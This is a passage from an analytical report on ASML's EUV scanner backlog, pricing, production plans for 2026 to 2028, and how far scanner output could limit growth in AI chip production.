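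A shortage is more likely when many orders arrive at once after a weak period, as they did at the end of 2020 and the end of 2025. Six year-ends are too few to establish a rule, but they do show that a bigger backlog does not necessarily mean tighter supply.

### How idle capacity and a full order book can coexist

Suppose ASML can build 60 scanners a year and has orders for 90, enough for a year and a half of work. But if customers want 40 next year and 50 the year after, ASML will have 20 unused production slots next year and 10 the year after, unless new orders arrive in time to fill them.

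Something like this happened in 2024, when chipmakers postponed scanners that stayed in the backlog.

The backlog also included machines that had little to do with near-term demand for Low-NA scanners. High-NA sales in 2025 came from orders that chipmakers had already placed, and ASML expected larger High-NA shipments only from 2028, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The backlog also held Chinese DUV orders left over from the earlier shortage. These orders could not give Low-NA assembly teams work, and ASML had worked through them by January 2026.

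### Did shortages inflate the orders?

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed the causes of what they called the bullwhip effect, in which orders often vary more than sales and the variation grows at each step away from the final customer. One cause they modelled is rationing. When buyers expect a supplier to allocate scarce goods in proportion to orders, each has a reason to order more than it needs.

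Suppose two chipmakers each want 40 scanners and ASML can build 60. If both order 40, each gets 30. If one orders 80 while the other still orders 40, the first gets two-thirds of the supply, the 40 it wanted, and the second gets 20. The second then has reason to order 80 too. If it does, both get 30 again, but the order book shows demand for 160 scanners instead of the real 80. Once supply catches up, the extra orders disappear.

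Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang suggested that suppliers could allocate goods by past sales instead of current orders, and make orders harder to cancel. The problem is already somewhat limited for ASML because it has few customers, knows their fabs well and can ask whether a building will be ready. In October 2026 it was holding back orders for 2029 and 2030, partly to check whether buildings would be ready.

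The slowdown gives a rough test of how many EUV orders from 2021 and 2022 were for machines that chipmakers never intended to buy. If there were many, cancellations should have cut deeply into the backlog once the shortage eased, but the EUV backlog barely fell. ASML reported only the net figure, so new orders could have offset some cancellations, but they seem unlikely to have offset many because new orders were weak. Chipmakers probably more often ordered machines they did want, but too early.

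Exaggerated forecasts, which cost customers nothing, would have done more to inflate ASML's 2022 capacity plan than its backlog.

Orders can also swing widely without chipmakers overstating their needs. A chipmaker with 100 scanners that wants 10 percent more capacity orders ten. If it decides it needs 20 percent more instead, its order doubles, although its target has risen by only 9 percent, from 110 scanners to 120.

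### Down payments

In October 2026, Dassen called the down payments "enough to hurt," KSL reported. They make it expensive to order a scanner and then cancel.

ASML also took large down payments during the previous shortage. At the end of 2021 it held €8.5 billion of them, about a third of the estimated backlog. Dassen did not give a percentage for the new down payments, but if they are 30 percent, a customer would put down about €70 million on a €235 million scanner.

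A down payment of that size should stop a chipmaker from ordering machines it has no plan for, but it may not stop one from ordering extra as insurance. If there is a 25 percent chance that a chipmaker will need one more scanner, ordering it carries an expected loss of about €53 million in forfeited money. The order is still worth placing if needing the scanner and not having it would cost the chipmaker more than €210 million. A chipmaker with a finished fab and customers waiting could easily lose more than that.

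Down payments also give a chipmaker a strong reason to postpone an order instead of cancelling it. Cancelling forfeits the money, while a two-year delay may cost only the interest on it, depending on the contract. If AI demand weakened, chipmakers would probably delay orders first, and the backlog could stay high for some time. The new down payments therefore make the size of the backlog a worse warning of a downturn, even though they make today's orders more believable.

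### What did an average scanner cost?

Dividing EUV system sales by the number of systems recognised gives an average price. From 2024 the average includes High-NA machines, which cost much more.

ASML's annual report doesn't list High-NA prices, but its sales figures allow an estimate. High-NA sales rose by €0.7 billion in 2025, when ASML recognised revenue from two more of these systems than in 2024. If the price was the same in both years, each system cost about €350 million. The Low-NA averages in the last column exclude two High-NA systems at that price in 2024 and four in 2025.

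| Year | EUV system sales (€bn) | EUV systems | Average, all EUV (€m) | Average, Low-NA only (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.8 | 26 | 108 | 108 |
| 2020 | 4.5 | 31 | 145 | 145 |
| 2021 | 6.3 | 42 | 150 | 150 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 40 | 175 | 175 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 53 | 172 | 172 |
| 2024 | 8.3 | 44 | 189 | about 181 |
| 2025 | 11.6 | 48 | 242 | about 232 |

The Low-NA estimate for 2025 isn't very sensitive to the High-NA price. If the 2024 High-NA machines had cost €250 million or €400 million each, the Low-NA average for 2025 would still be between €230 million and €236 million.

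On these figures, the price of a Low-NA scanner rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025. But ASML had switched from selling mostly the NXE:3600D to mostly the NXE:3800E, which is 37.5 percent faster.

Dividing price by speed removes most of that difference:

- 2022: €175 million / 160 = €1.09 million per wafer-per-hour
- 2023: €172 million / 160 = €1.08 million
- 2025: €232 million / 220 = €1.05 million

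ASML still sold some of the older model in 2025. If that model made up a fifth of the units sold, the average speed would be 208 wafers an hour and the price would be €1.12 million for each wafer per hour of capacity, 4 percent above 2023. Either way, the price of printing capacity hardly changed.

The other years don't fit the calculation as well. The 2024 average is probably too low, because later upgrades to the first NXE:3800Es moved part of their price out of system sales. Before 2022, ASML quoted scanner speeds at a lower exposure dose than it uses for the newer models, so the speeds aren't comparable.

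### Pricing by value

ASML says it uses value-based pricing. It estimates how much a new machine is worth to the customer and charges a share of that value, rather than adding a margin to its costs. Customers will pay more for a scanner that prints 37.5 percent more wafers an hour because it does the work of more than one older machine and takes up less space in a crowded cleanroom.

In July 2026 Dassen told investors that ASML had always shared this value equitably with customers. According to Statementdog, he said that as a result, average price had correlated very strongly with throughput. Customers paid for the extra speed and got other improvements free, such as sharper images and better alignment between chip layers (overlay).

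The sales figures support what he said. If price had risen exactly in line with throughput, the 2023 average of €172 million would have become €236 million for a scanner at full NXE:3800E speed, which is close to the €232 million estimated for 2025.

More surprisingly, prices show almost no sign of the shortage of 2021 and 2022. The scanners ASML recognised as revenue in 2023 were mostly ordered in those years, when customers said they wanted far more machines than it could make. With no competitors, ASML could have charged a lot more. Yet its average price was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022, for mostly the same model.

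### Why ration by queue?

ASML has good reasons not to charge the highest price it could get during a shortage. It sells to the same five companies repeatedly, and it needs them to plan their future processes around its machines years before buying them. A chipmaker that expects to be overcharged in the next shortage can design chips with fewer EUV layers or delay moving to High-NA. In its latest customer survey, ASML found that customers' trust depended mainly on its transparency and its "commitment to fairness and mutual success".

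Selling scarce scanners to the highest bidder could also hurt ASML's weaker customers. If TSMC outbid everyone, Intel and Samsung would fall further behind, and ASML would depend even more on one buyer. ASML has also decided to keep slots open for later customers in 2029 and 2030, which suggests that it isn't only trying to get the highest price this year.

Because ASML agrees prices a year or more before delivery, it also can't do much about machines it has already sold.

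Average prices were also stable in the 2024 slump. ASML had spare capacity, but the averages give no sign of large discounts on Low-NA scanners. Discounts would probably have gained it little. Intel's Ohio fab was still at basement level, so Intel would have had nowhere to put a scanner even at a 20 percent discount.

ASML's price per unit of throughput was therefore about the same in the 2022 shortage as in the 2024 slump, so stable prices are equally weak evidence of slack and of scarcity.

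### The price rises planned for 2027 and 2028

In July 2026 ASML began to describe its prices differently. Dassen agreed with an analyst that scanners were worth more to customers than in other circumstances, which gave ASML "more flexibility for pricing", and said the company was already acting on it. When another analyst asked whether the price of the same machine might rise, he said ASML had better pricing power, which should show "over time", though "not tomorrow".

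Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, noted a same-day DIGITIMES report that ASML planned to raise prices across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer. KSL reported that by October ASML was saying it would benefit from price increases in 2027 and 2028.

ASML's 2026 forecast showed little sign of higher prices. The company expected EUV system sales to grow by more than 45 percent, to at least €16.8 billion, with about 65 Low-NA scanners and four or five High-NA ones. If the High-NA machines still cost €350 million each, that leaves roughly €232 million to €237 million per Low-NA scanner, about the same as in 2025. ASML was also selling the last of the slower NXE:3600Ds, which would hold the average down. Dassen expected higher profit margins in the second half of the year, but he attributed this to newer EUV configurations,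 more DUV immersion machines, strong upgrade sales and higher volume.

The average Low-NA price will rise in 2027 even if ASML doesn't change how it charges. Dassen said that 30 percent more scanners would give customers about 45 percent more wafer capacity because the mix would be faster, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That is about 12 percent more capacity per scanner. If prices kept following throughput, the Low-NA average would rise from about €235 million to about €262 million. Only a larger increase would mean that ASML was charging more for the same capacity.

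This effect will continue for years. ASML had already raised the speed of the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, specified the next model at 260 and expected to reach 330 in 2031 (ASML, 2026). At €1.05 million for each wafer per hour of capacity, a 330-wafer machine would cost almost €350 million, about as much as a High-NA scanner did in 2025.

A real price rise would still be a useful sign of scarcity, since ASML didn't noticeably raise the price of printing capacity after the last shortage. But it wouldn't be proof, because under value-based pricing ASML can charge more whenever chips become more valuable, even if it can build every scanner that customers want. The timing fits both explanations, since chip prices and scanner orders rose together in 2026.

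### Does the price put buyers off?

A scanner costs little compared with the value of the chips it prints. At the 6,400 wafers a month estimated earlier, one scanner supports about 77,000 finished wafers a year. A price of €235 million spread over five years comes to about €600 per wafer.

If the chipmaker sells each wafer for €15,000, a round number for an advanced logic process, the scanner accounts for about 4 percent of the selling price. Raising the scanner's price by a fifth would add around €120 to the cost of each wafer, or 0.8 percent of the selling price. If the scanner ran at half that speed, both percentages would double but still be small.

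A chipmaker can lose much more by not having the scanner. In a fab that has everything else it needs, one missing scanner would reduce sales by about €1.15 billion a year. If half of that is gross profit, the lost profit in one year is more than twice the price of the machine, so a €70 million down payment may not deter a chipmaker that fears running short.

The gap is wider for the companies that buy AI chips. A wafer might hold 60 large AI processors selling for €20,000 each, again in round numbers, and be worth €1.2 million before the cost of memory and packaging. The scanner's €600 is about 0.05 percent of that. But most of this value goes to the chip's designer, so TSMC has to compare the price of a scanner with what it earns on the wafer itself.

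The planned price rises look affordable even for TSMC. If it bought 30 scanners in a year and each cost 10 percent more, it would pay about €700 million extra, a little over 1 percent of its planned 2026 capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion. Its reported resistance to the increases looks more like bargaining over who keeps the profit than a sign that it would buy many fewer machines.

These calculations apply when a chipmaker without another scanner would have to make fewer chips. Price matters more when the chipmaker can print the same layer another way. Memory makers, for instance, can use DUV multi-patterning for some DRAM layers. Fouquet wrote in the 2025 annual report that memory makers had adopted more EUV because the cost per exposure had fallen. The price per unit of throughput was roughly flat, so the saving probably came mostly from more reliable machines and lower operating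 costs.

### TSMC's objection to High-NA

TSMC's view of High-NA is the clearest case of price deterring a buyer. On the July call, a UBS analyst cited recent TSMC comments that High-NA systems were too expensive. He suggested TSMC might be able to print the same patterns at a competitive cost with three exposures on a Low-NA scanner.

The estimated prices help explain the dispute. A High-NA scanner that costs €350 million and processes 175 wafers an hour works out to €2.0 million per wafer per hour of capacity, 1.9 times as much as a Low-NA scanner. If High-NA replaces one Low-NA exposure, it nearly doubles the scanner cost of that layer. The costs are about equal if it replaces two exposures, and High-NA is 37 percent cheaper if it replaces three, before counting the extra masks and process steps it saves.

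The comparison assumes that both machines run for the same share of the time, but High-NA is still less mature and may run less. If a High-NA scanner runs 60 percent of the time and a Low-NA scanner 80 percent, one High-NA exposure costs 26 percent more than two Low-NA exposures and only 16 percent less than three. A chipmaker with few layers that need three exposures could reasonably wait to buy High-NA.

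Fouquet answered that High-NA would become cheaper than the existing methods once it was as mature as Low-NA. He said investors had raised the same doubts about Low-NA in 2018 and 2019, and he called Intel's use of High-NA in production perhaps the strongest sign so far that ASML was reaching that point. The arithmetic supports his claim for layers that need three or four exposures, but it doesn't show how many such layers TSMC will have.

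High-NA sales are therefore limited mainly by demand, and price is one of the reasons. TSMC has rejected High-NA as too expensive, but this adds to demand for Low-NA EUV scanners, which are already in short supply. If TSMC prints a layer with three Low-NA exposures instead of one High-NA exposure, it needs about 2.4 Low-NA scanners for every High-NA scanner it avoids buying.

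## Has ASML become the limit since the 2026 surge in orders?

By the second half of 2026 ASML was probably shipping Low-NA scanners about as fast as it could build them, although in July it said it was still meeting chipmakers' requests. In October it said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand. More scanners might not mean more chips, because chipmakers also need finished cleanrooms to put them in.

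### How the plan grew during 2026

In April, ASML (2026) told investors that it would build at least 60 Low-NA scanners that year and raise its capacity to at least 80 in 2027. KSL reported that Fouquet also promised shareholders that month that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In July, ASML (2026) raised the plan to about 65 scanners for 2026 and about 30 percent more for 2027, and said it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. On the call, Dassen put those increases at 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

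| Date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Forecast of total 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | At least 60 | At least 80 | No figure | €36–40 billion |
| July | About 65 | About 85 | 110 under investigation | €43–45 billion |
| October | No new figure | Planned supply below demand | 110 planned, perhaps a dozen more under investigation | €44–45 billion |

In September, JPMorgan analysts who had met Dassen said that ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 EUV scanners in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. The dozen scanners that KSL mentioned in October would bring the total to about 122. ASML does not seem to have published a newer plan by early December, and has scheduled its next long-term investor update for 10 June 2027.

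The plans for 2026 and 2027 each rose by only about five scanners between April and July. At around €235 million each, five scanners are worth about €1.2 billion, but the midpoint of ASML's 2026 sales forecast rose by €6 billion. Some of the difference may reflect a cautious forecast in April. The rest probably came largely from upgrades, DUV machines and measuring equipment, which suggests ASML found EUV output harder to raise at short notice than its other sales.

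The planned increase is larger when measured in wafers than in scanners. If the 65 scanners of 2026 average 210 wafers an hour, a guess that allows for the last of the slower NXE:3600Ds, they would add about 13,700 wafers an hour of printing capacity. ASML plans to make its 260-wafer-an-hour model, the NXE:3800F, in full volume in 2028. If all 110 scanners that year were the new model, they would add 28,600 wafers an hour, about twice as much from 69 percent more machines.

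### More scanners from the same buildings

ASML started building its second large campus, in Eindhoven, on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The first phase of the campus will not open until 2029, so ASML has to find room elsewhere for the extra scanners of 2027 and 2028. In July, Fouquet said both 30 percent increases would fit into ASML's existing cleanrooms.

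The main way to do this is to finish each scanner sooner. Dassen told reporters in July that a few quarters earlier, ASML had needed about 22 weeks to take a scanner from the start of cleanroom production to shipment. It was now trying to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

A simple formula shows how much this helps:

scanners in the cleanroom at one time = yearly output × build time in weeks / 52

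| Yearly output | Scanners in the cleanroom at 22 weeks | At 15.5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (2025) | 19 | 13 |
| 65 (2026) | 28 | 19 |
| 85 (2027) | 36 | 25 |
| 110 (2028) | 47 | 33 |
| 122 (2028, with a dozen more) | 52 | 36 |

At the shorter build time, ASML could make 65 scanners a year in the space previously needed for 44. To make 110 a year, it would need room to build about 14 more scanners at once than it did in 2025. Some of that room was probably idle during the slowdown, and ASML was also taking space from research. Dassen said it was reorganising its cleanroom cabins, the enclosed bays where it assembles scanners, to use all of them for output.

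ASML is saving part of the time by testing less. Dassen said it could shorten the testing protocol without lowering quality, and that customers were open to this. As with the fast shipments of 2022, more faults may turn up after delivery, when ASML's installation teams have to fix them in the customer's fab. If a scanner ships six weeks earlier but takes six weeks longer to start working, the shipment count rises but the chipmaker can't use the scanner any sooner.

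Moving space from research could also slow later work on faster models. ASML gave no sign of this in 2026. In April it raised the planned speed of the NXE:3800F from 250 to 260 wafers an hour, and in July Fouquet said that the changes would not reduce High-NA supply.

The remaining way for ASML to increase output is to get more parts from its suppliers. Building scanners faster in Veldhoven raises output only if more lenses, lasers and other modules arrive. Dassen said ASML was working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks.

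Upgrades add printing capacity too. Raising 22 NXE:3800Es from 220 to 230 wafers an hour adds as much capacity as one new scanner running at 220. Upgrades need no assembly space at ASML and no extra room in the customer's fab, so they are especially useful when both are scarce.

### Were the 2026 shipments already at the ceiling?

ASML's statements in July suggest that demand still determined how many machines it shipped. The company said higher output had allowed it to meet customers' requests for additional machines. When a TD Cowen analyst asked whether ASML was meeting demand, Fouquet answered that it had the capacity but that demand was still changing, according to Benzinga.

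In July, another analyst asked whether 85 was a ceiling for 2027. Dassen called it the "balance" between what customers were asking for and what ASML had so far asked of itself and its suppliers. He said ASML would see what else it could do if customers needed considerably more, so the company did not regard 85 as a physical maximum.

But ASML could meet every request it received and still ship fewer scanners than chipmakers would have taken with immediate delivery. Delivery takes a year or more, so a chipmaker that wanted another scanner in December 2026 had little reason to ask for it in July. It could ask for one in 2027 instead, or buy upgrades.

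Upgrade sales suggest that some chipmakers were in this position. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML's income from servicing and upgrading installed machines was almost €300 million above its forecast. Dassen said in ASML's results video that customers were looking for more productivity. In the chip downturn of 2023, by contrast, customers had put upgrades off. The upgrade sales are only moderate evidence, because an upgrade can be good value even when new scanners are plentiful.

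The pace of sales during the year also suggests that ASML's production is catching up with its orders. ASML reported €7.9 billion of EUV system sales in the first half, including three High-NA machines. If those cost about €350 million each and a Low-NA scanner cost between €220 million and €235 million, ASML sold 29 to 31 Low-NA scanners in six months. To reach 65 for the year, it would have to ship 34 to 36 in the second half, an annual rate of about 70.

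Output was probably rising within the second half too. ASML's total sales were €8.8 billion in the first quarter, €9.3 billion in the second and €11.7 billion in the third. Its October forecast leaves €14.2–15.2 billion for the fourth, at least 60 percent more than the first quarter's total. These totals cover all products and could reflect the timing of customer acceptance, but they fit ASML's April statement that it was speeding up production each quarter.

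ASML therefore probably shipped close to its ready capacity for much of 2026. But 65 is not a lasting maximum, because ready capacity was higher in December than in January. The evidence also doesn't show how many more scanners chipmakers would have taken. ASML's shortage warning in October was about 2027 and 2028, and the company still hasn't said that it fell short in 2026.

### What the slowdown cost

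ASML once planned to have capacity for 90 Low-NA scanners by 2025 or 2026, but it expected to ship about 65 in 2026. Limited floor space explains only part of the gap. The cleanroom space that can produce 110 scanners a year at the shorter build time would produce about 78 at the old build time of 22 weeks. ASML therefore already had most of the floor space it needed for 90, if it was willing to use research space as well.

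ASML had more trouble with people and parts. In 2024 it had slowed its spending on both while it kept spending on buildings. The effect is clearest in DUV. In July ASML said it had worked with its suppliers to "reaccelerate" output of immersion scanners, which had started the year slowly. It expected to ship about 130 in 2026, no more than in 2025, although demand had grown.

EUV suppliers seem to have been better prepared. In 2021 they started work on a scanner's modules about 20 months before it was installed. If that was still true, modules started after orders surged in late 2025 would reach chipmakers' fabs only in mid-2027. Yet ASML planned to ship 21 more Low-NA scanners in 2026 than it had sold in 2025, so it must have had parts in stock or on order, or suppliers must have become much faster. The EUV inventory ASML built up in 2024, partly to prepare for growth, may explain much of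 the increase, but ASML does not seem to have said so.

It is hard to say how many sales ASML lost in 2026 by having capacity for 65 scanners instead of 90. If it was meeting nearly all requests in July, most of the extra capacity would have gone unused that year. The effect is larger in 2027. If ASML had reached 90 in 2026 and then raised output by the same 30 percent, it could have supplied 117 scanners in 2027 instead of 85. This comparison may overstate the difference, since ASML might have run out of cleanroom space first.

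### The shortage ASML announced in October

On 14 October Fouquet said that customers kept raising their short- and medium-term forecasts, mainly because of the expected size and duration of AI investment. He said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would therefore not fully meet demand. "So we have to do more," he said, "especially in 2028 and beyond", Xinhua reported.

Three months earlier, Dassen had described 85 scanners as a balance. ASML had not lowered its output plans since then, so the shortage came from higher demand. ASML did not say how many scanners short it would be. The extra dozen under investigation would raise 2028 output by 11 percent, but this is a poor measure of the shortage because ASML may be adding as many as it can build rather than as many as customers want.

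The evidence that ASML is the limit is stronger for 2027 than for 2028. In July, ASML already had orders for nearly all its 2027 Low-NA output. Dassen said then that ASML did not have orders for 110 scanners for 2028, but was preparing for that many because of strong signals from customers. More orders had come in by October, but chipmakers can still revise a forecast for two years ahead, as they did after 2022.

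Some analysts doubt that demand will last. Janardan Menon of the investment bank Jefferies told Reuters that scepticism about "very high 2028 and 2029 expectations" was the main reason ASML's shares had become cheaper relative to its expected profits. He pointed to the cost of financing AI projects and shortages of electricity for data centres. Either could lead AI companies to buy fewer chips, and chipmakers could then postpone scanners again.

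ASML probably can't increase EUV shipments much in 2027. If suppliers started extra modules on the day of Fouquet's statement and still needed 20 months, chipmakers would get the scanners around June 2028. ASML can speed up somewhat using parts it has already ordered, as it did in 2026, but the long production time would explain why Fouquet spoke mainly of 2028 and later.

### Scanners or cleanrooms?

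People in the industry disagree about whether ASML is what limits chip production. Han Dieperink, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Aureus, told Reuters that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". His view adds little independent evidence, because Aureus owns ASML shares and he relied largely on what ASML's management had said. Mark Sloan of Stonehage Fleming, another shareholder, also thought supply was more likely than demand to hold ASML back.

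The Next Web wrote in July that ASML's shipments ultimately determine how fast AI data centres can be built. At the time, ASML was still telling investors that it could meet its customers' requests. Data centres also need electricity, memory and finance, and a shortage of any of these can delay construction before a shortage of scanners does.

TSMC, the largest buyer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. On 15 October, the day after ASML announced the shortage, TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending plan at $60–64 billion. The unchanged plan is weak evidence about scanner supply, because even if TSMC bought half of the 65 Low-NA scanners in 2026, they would cost about $8.5 billion, or 14 percent of its spending. TSMC had also presumably ordered that year's EUV scanners long before October.

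Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that chipmakers' cleanroom space would be a tighter limit than scanners in 2026 and 2027. There is good reason to expect this, because the space available in those years depends largely on what chipmakers started building in 2024 and 2025, when Intel and Samsung were postponing fabs. In July 2026 Fouquet said that memory makers were planning several "megafabs", but the new capacity would arrive in phases over the coming years.

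ASML's October statement is evidence against Patel's view for 2027. If cleanroom space were the tighter limit, customers should not want more than the 85 scanners ASML planned to make, because they would have nowhere to put them. Either some customers will have space for scanners that ASML can't deliver, or they expect to open fabs that will not be ready in time, as happened in 2023.

Chipmakers can also use more EUV without new buildings. When a memory maker replaces several DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure, it no longer needs some of the etching and coating steps between them. This frees floor space for other equipment. A shortage of cleanroom space can therefore make EUV scanners, especially fast ones, more attractive, although the chipmaker has to interrupt production to make the change.

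The limit may also differ from one company to another. Suppose TSMC has room for 35 scanners in 2027 and has secured all 35, while the other chipmakers have room for 60 and can get only the remaining 50. Equipment supply wouldn't limit TSMC, but the others would be ten scanners short. If a few new fabs then opened late and reduced the others' room to 45, ASML would have five scanners left over.

A typical TSMC fab module needs four to eight scanners, so delays to two or three modules could eliminate a shortage of a dozen. For 2026, Patel's view is consistent with ASML's July statements, since chipmakers without free cleanrooms would have made few further requests for ASML to refuse. For 2027, ASML's order book is full, so scanners are the more likely limit, at least for chipmakers that ordered late, though fab construction could still change that.

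### Is Zeiss holding ASML back?

ASML's 2025 annual report lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on ASML's output, but Fouquet said in October 2026 that Zeiss was not holding ASML back.

The two statements are compatible if Zeiss can keep up with ASML's current plan. ASML checks its targets with its main suppliers, so Zeiss had presumably agreed to support 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. It might not be able to supply optics for 150 if ASML asked.

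If ASML has enough cleanroom space and optics for its plan, the immediate limit is probably how quickly its staff can assemble, test and install scanners. Fouquet said in July that ASML had the space and the "recipe" and that the question was how fast it had to execute. But if assembly speed were the only limit, ASML should be able to add scanners in 2027 by building each one faster. It is looking mainly at 2028 instead, which suggests that it would also need more trained staff, more parts or both, and that these take more than a year to arrange.

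Optics also limit which models ASML can build. The older NXE:3600D uses its own type of Zeiss optics, and Dassen said in July that ASML expected to use nearly all the remaining ones in 2026. One or two of the scanners might slip into 2027. After that, chipmakers that would accept the older model will have to wait for a newer one.

### Why ASML is not yet taking orders for 2029 and 2030

By October some chipmakers wanted to order scanners for 2029 and even 2030. KSL reported that ASML was holding off to keep places for later customers and to assess its own ability to deliver and its customers' readiness.

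A customer that orders late could be one of the current five or a new company. KSL named Elon Musk's proposed chip factory, TeraFab, as a possible large buyer. If the existing chipmakers booked every slot through 2030, a new company could not make advanced chips in volume before then, however much money it had.

ASML can wait a while for orders without losing output. If making the modules and installing a scanner takes 20 months, suppliers would have to start in about May 2027 for a machine due in January 2029. But expanding a supplier's factory takes longer, and Zeiss or Trumpf may hesitate to invest without firm orders. ASML would then have to use its own forecast to decide how much capacity to ask them for, as it did in July 2026, when it began preparing for 110 scanners before chipmakers had ordered that many.

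## What do past shipments say about maximum output under takeoff-level demand?

In some forecasts of AI progress, the growth of EUV scanner shipments limits how fast AI computing power can grow. This argument matters most for a takeoff.

The argument has already failed if taken literally. Yearly EUV shipments rose from 54 in 2022 to about 70 planned for 2026, including High-NA. TSMC projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold over the same four years, according to index.vn's *TSMC raises global chip market forecast to $1.5 trillion*. Scanners last for many years, so the number in use more than doubled even though yearly shipments grew slowly. AI chips also used wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs.

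Once AI has taken nearly all advanced wafers from other uses, further growth has to come from more scanners, faster scanners or better chips. The number of scanners then matters a great deal, but past shipments show only the smaller of supply and demand in each year.

### A trend depends on where it starts

The table extends four growth rates to 2030. It counts only Low-NA scanners, using shipments for 2022, recognised sales for the other past years and ASML's plans for 2026 and 2028.

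| Period | Low-NA scanners a year | Growth a year | If extended to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | 54 to 44 | −7% | 31 |
| 2018–2025 | 18 to 44 | 14% | 83 |
| 2025–2028 | 44 to 110 | 36% | 203 |
| 2025–2026 | 44 to 65 | 48% | 310 |

The lowest projection is a tenth of the highest, and both use the figures of the same company.

The 2022–2025 shipment trend is too low a guide to maximum output because it ends in a slump. ASML had spare capacity during the slump, so it shipped fewer machines than it could have built. It was also adding staff and parts more slowly, so even its true capacity in those years would be a poor guide to how fast it can grow when orders are strong.

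The 2025–2026 trend errs in the opposite direction, overstating how fast ASML can keep increasing output. ASML entered 2026 with idle cleanroom space and a stock of parts or unfinished machines, which it could quickly turn into shipments, but only once.

A better comparison uses two years when supply limited shipments. ASML shipped 26 scanners in 2019 and 54 in 2022, growth of 28 percent a year. This comparison is still rough, because orders weakened in between and fast shipment pulled some deliveries forward into 2022. Growth from 2022 to the 85 scanners planned for 2027, when supply will probably be the limit again, would be less than 10 percent a year. Most of the drop in the growth rate is due to the slump.

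### How many scanners does a gigawatt of AI chips need?

The best-known estimate of the ceiling starts from ASML's expected output instead of a trend. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, worked out how many AI chips the world's scanners could print in 2030. He measured the chips in gigawatts, meaning the electrical capacity of the data centres they would fill. His calculation goes as follows:

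1. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made on a 3 nm process, 6,000 on a 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.
2. Each 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million in all. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A scanner exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 scanners per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
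5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 scanners. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a number rising to 100 in 2030 gives about 700.
6. If all 700 worked only on AI chips, they could print 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

The arithmetic is sound, and the starting stock is consistent with ASML's accounts, which show 302 EUV systems sold from 2018 through 2025. The other inputs are less certain.

Patel's delivery figures were out of date within months. He thought that even a very aggressive expansion would take ASML only slightly above 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade, but in July ASML was preparing for 110 in 2028. Patel follows the industry closely, so this is a reason to be cautious about expert estimates of maximum output.

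Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the current model's full specification. Older machines are slower, and chipmakers often run scanners below specification, but 75 may still be too low for 2030. Patel said he was ignoring future gains in speed to keep the calculation simple. If the average scanner processed 110 wafers an hour, half of today's specification, a gigawatt would take 2.3 scanners, and the 700 scanners could print enough chips for about 300 gigawatts a year.

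Memory could instead lower the estimate, because DRAM makers are moving more layers to EUV. Subtracting the exposures for 3 nm wafers from Patel's total leaves 900,000 for the 176,000 other wafers, or about five each. If each DRAM wafer needed three more exposures, a gigawatt would take 4.2 scanners, and the estimate would fall to about 165 gigawatts.

### How much scanner time does AI get?

Patel himself said that AI wouldn't get all 700 scanners. Estimates of its share vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

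| Source | What it measures | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Output of 3–5 nm logic chips used by four AI chip designers | About 12% in 2025 |
| Enverus | EUV exposures worldwide | 20–25% in 2025, about 30% by 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | TSMC's 3 nm wafers, including processors and network chips for AI servers | Just under 60% in 2026, 86% in 2027 |

The 12 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, which also found that the same four designers used more than 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Memory and packaging therefore limited AI chip production in 2025 much more than the printing of logic wafers did. Scanners were not yet a constraint, because the industry's advanced logic output was eight times what AI was using.

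By March 2026, wafer capacity had become the main bottleneck and packaging was easing, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), the SemiAnalysis article that is the source of the 3 nm figures. All the main AI chip families were moving to TSMC's 3 nm process at once. The 3 nm figures cover only one process, so AI's share of all scanner time is lower, but they show how fast chipmakers can move capacity when AI buyers are more valuable customers.

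*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) summarises a far lower forecast from the energy research firm Enverus, which expects 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Even if AI got 30 percent of Patel's 700 scanners, that would be enough for 60 gigawatts, so Enverus must also expect fewer scanners or assume that each gigawatt takes more scanner time.

Enverus's forecast for 2030 looks low. Patel expected American data centres alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, making the chips for that would take about 70 scanners, roughly a fifth of those in use. That is close to Enverus's share for 2025, so its forecast implies little growth in the four years to 2030. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since chips can wait in stock and some data centre capacity isn't for AI.

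Under takeoff-level demand, AI's share would probably rise well above 30 percent, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI in 2026 would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin processors, if there were enough memory and packaging capacity. By Patel's ratio, that is two gigawatts of chips, and making them would require no new scanners.

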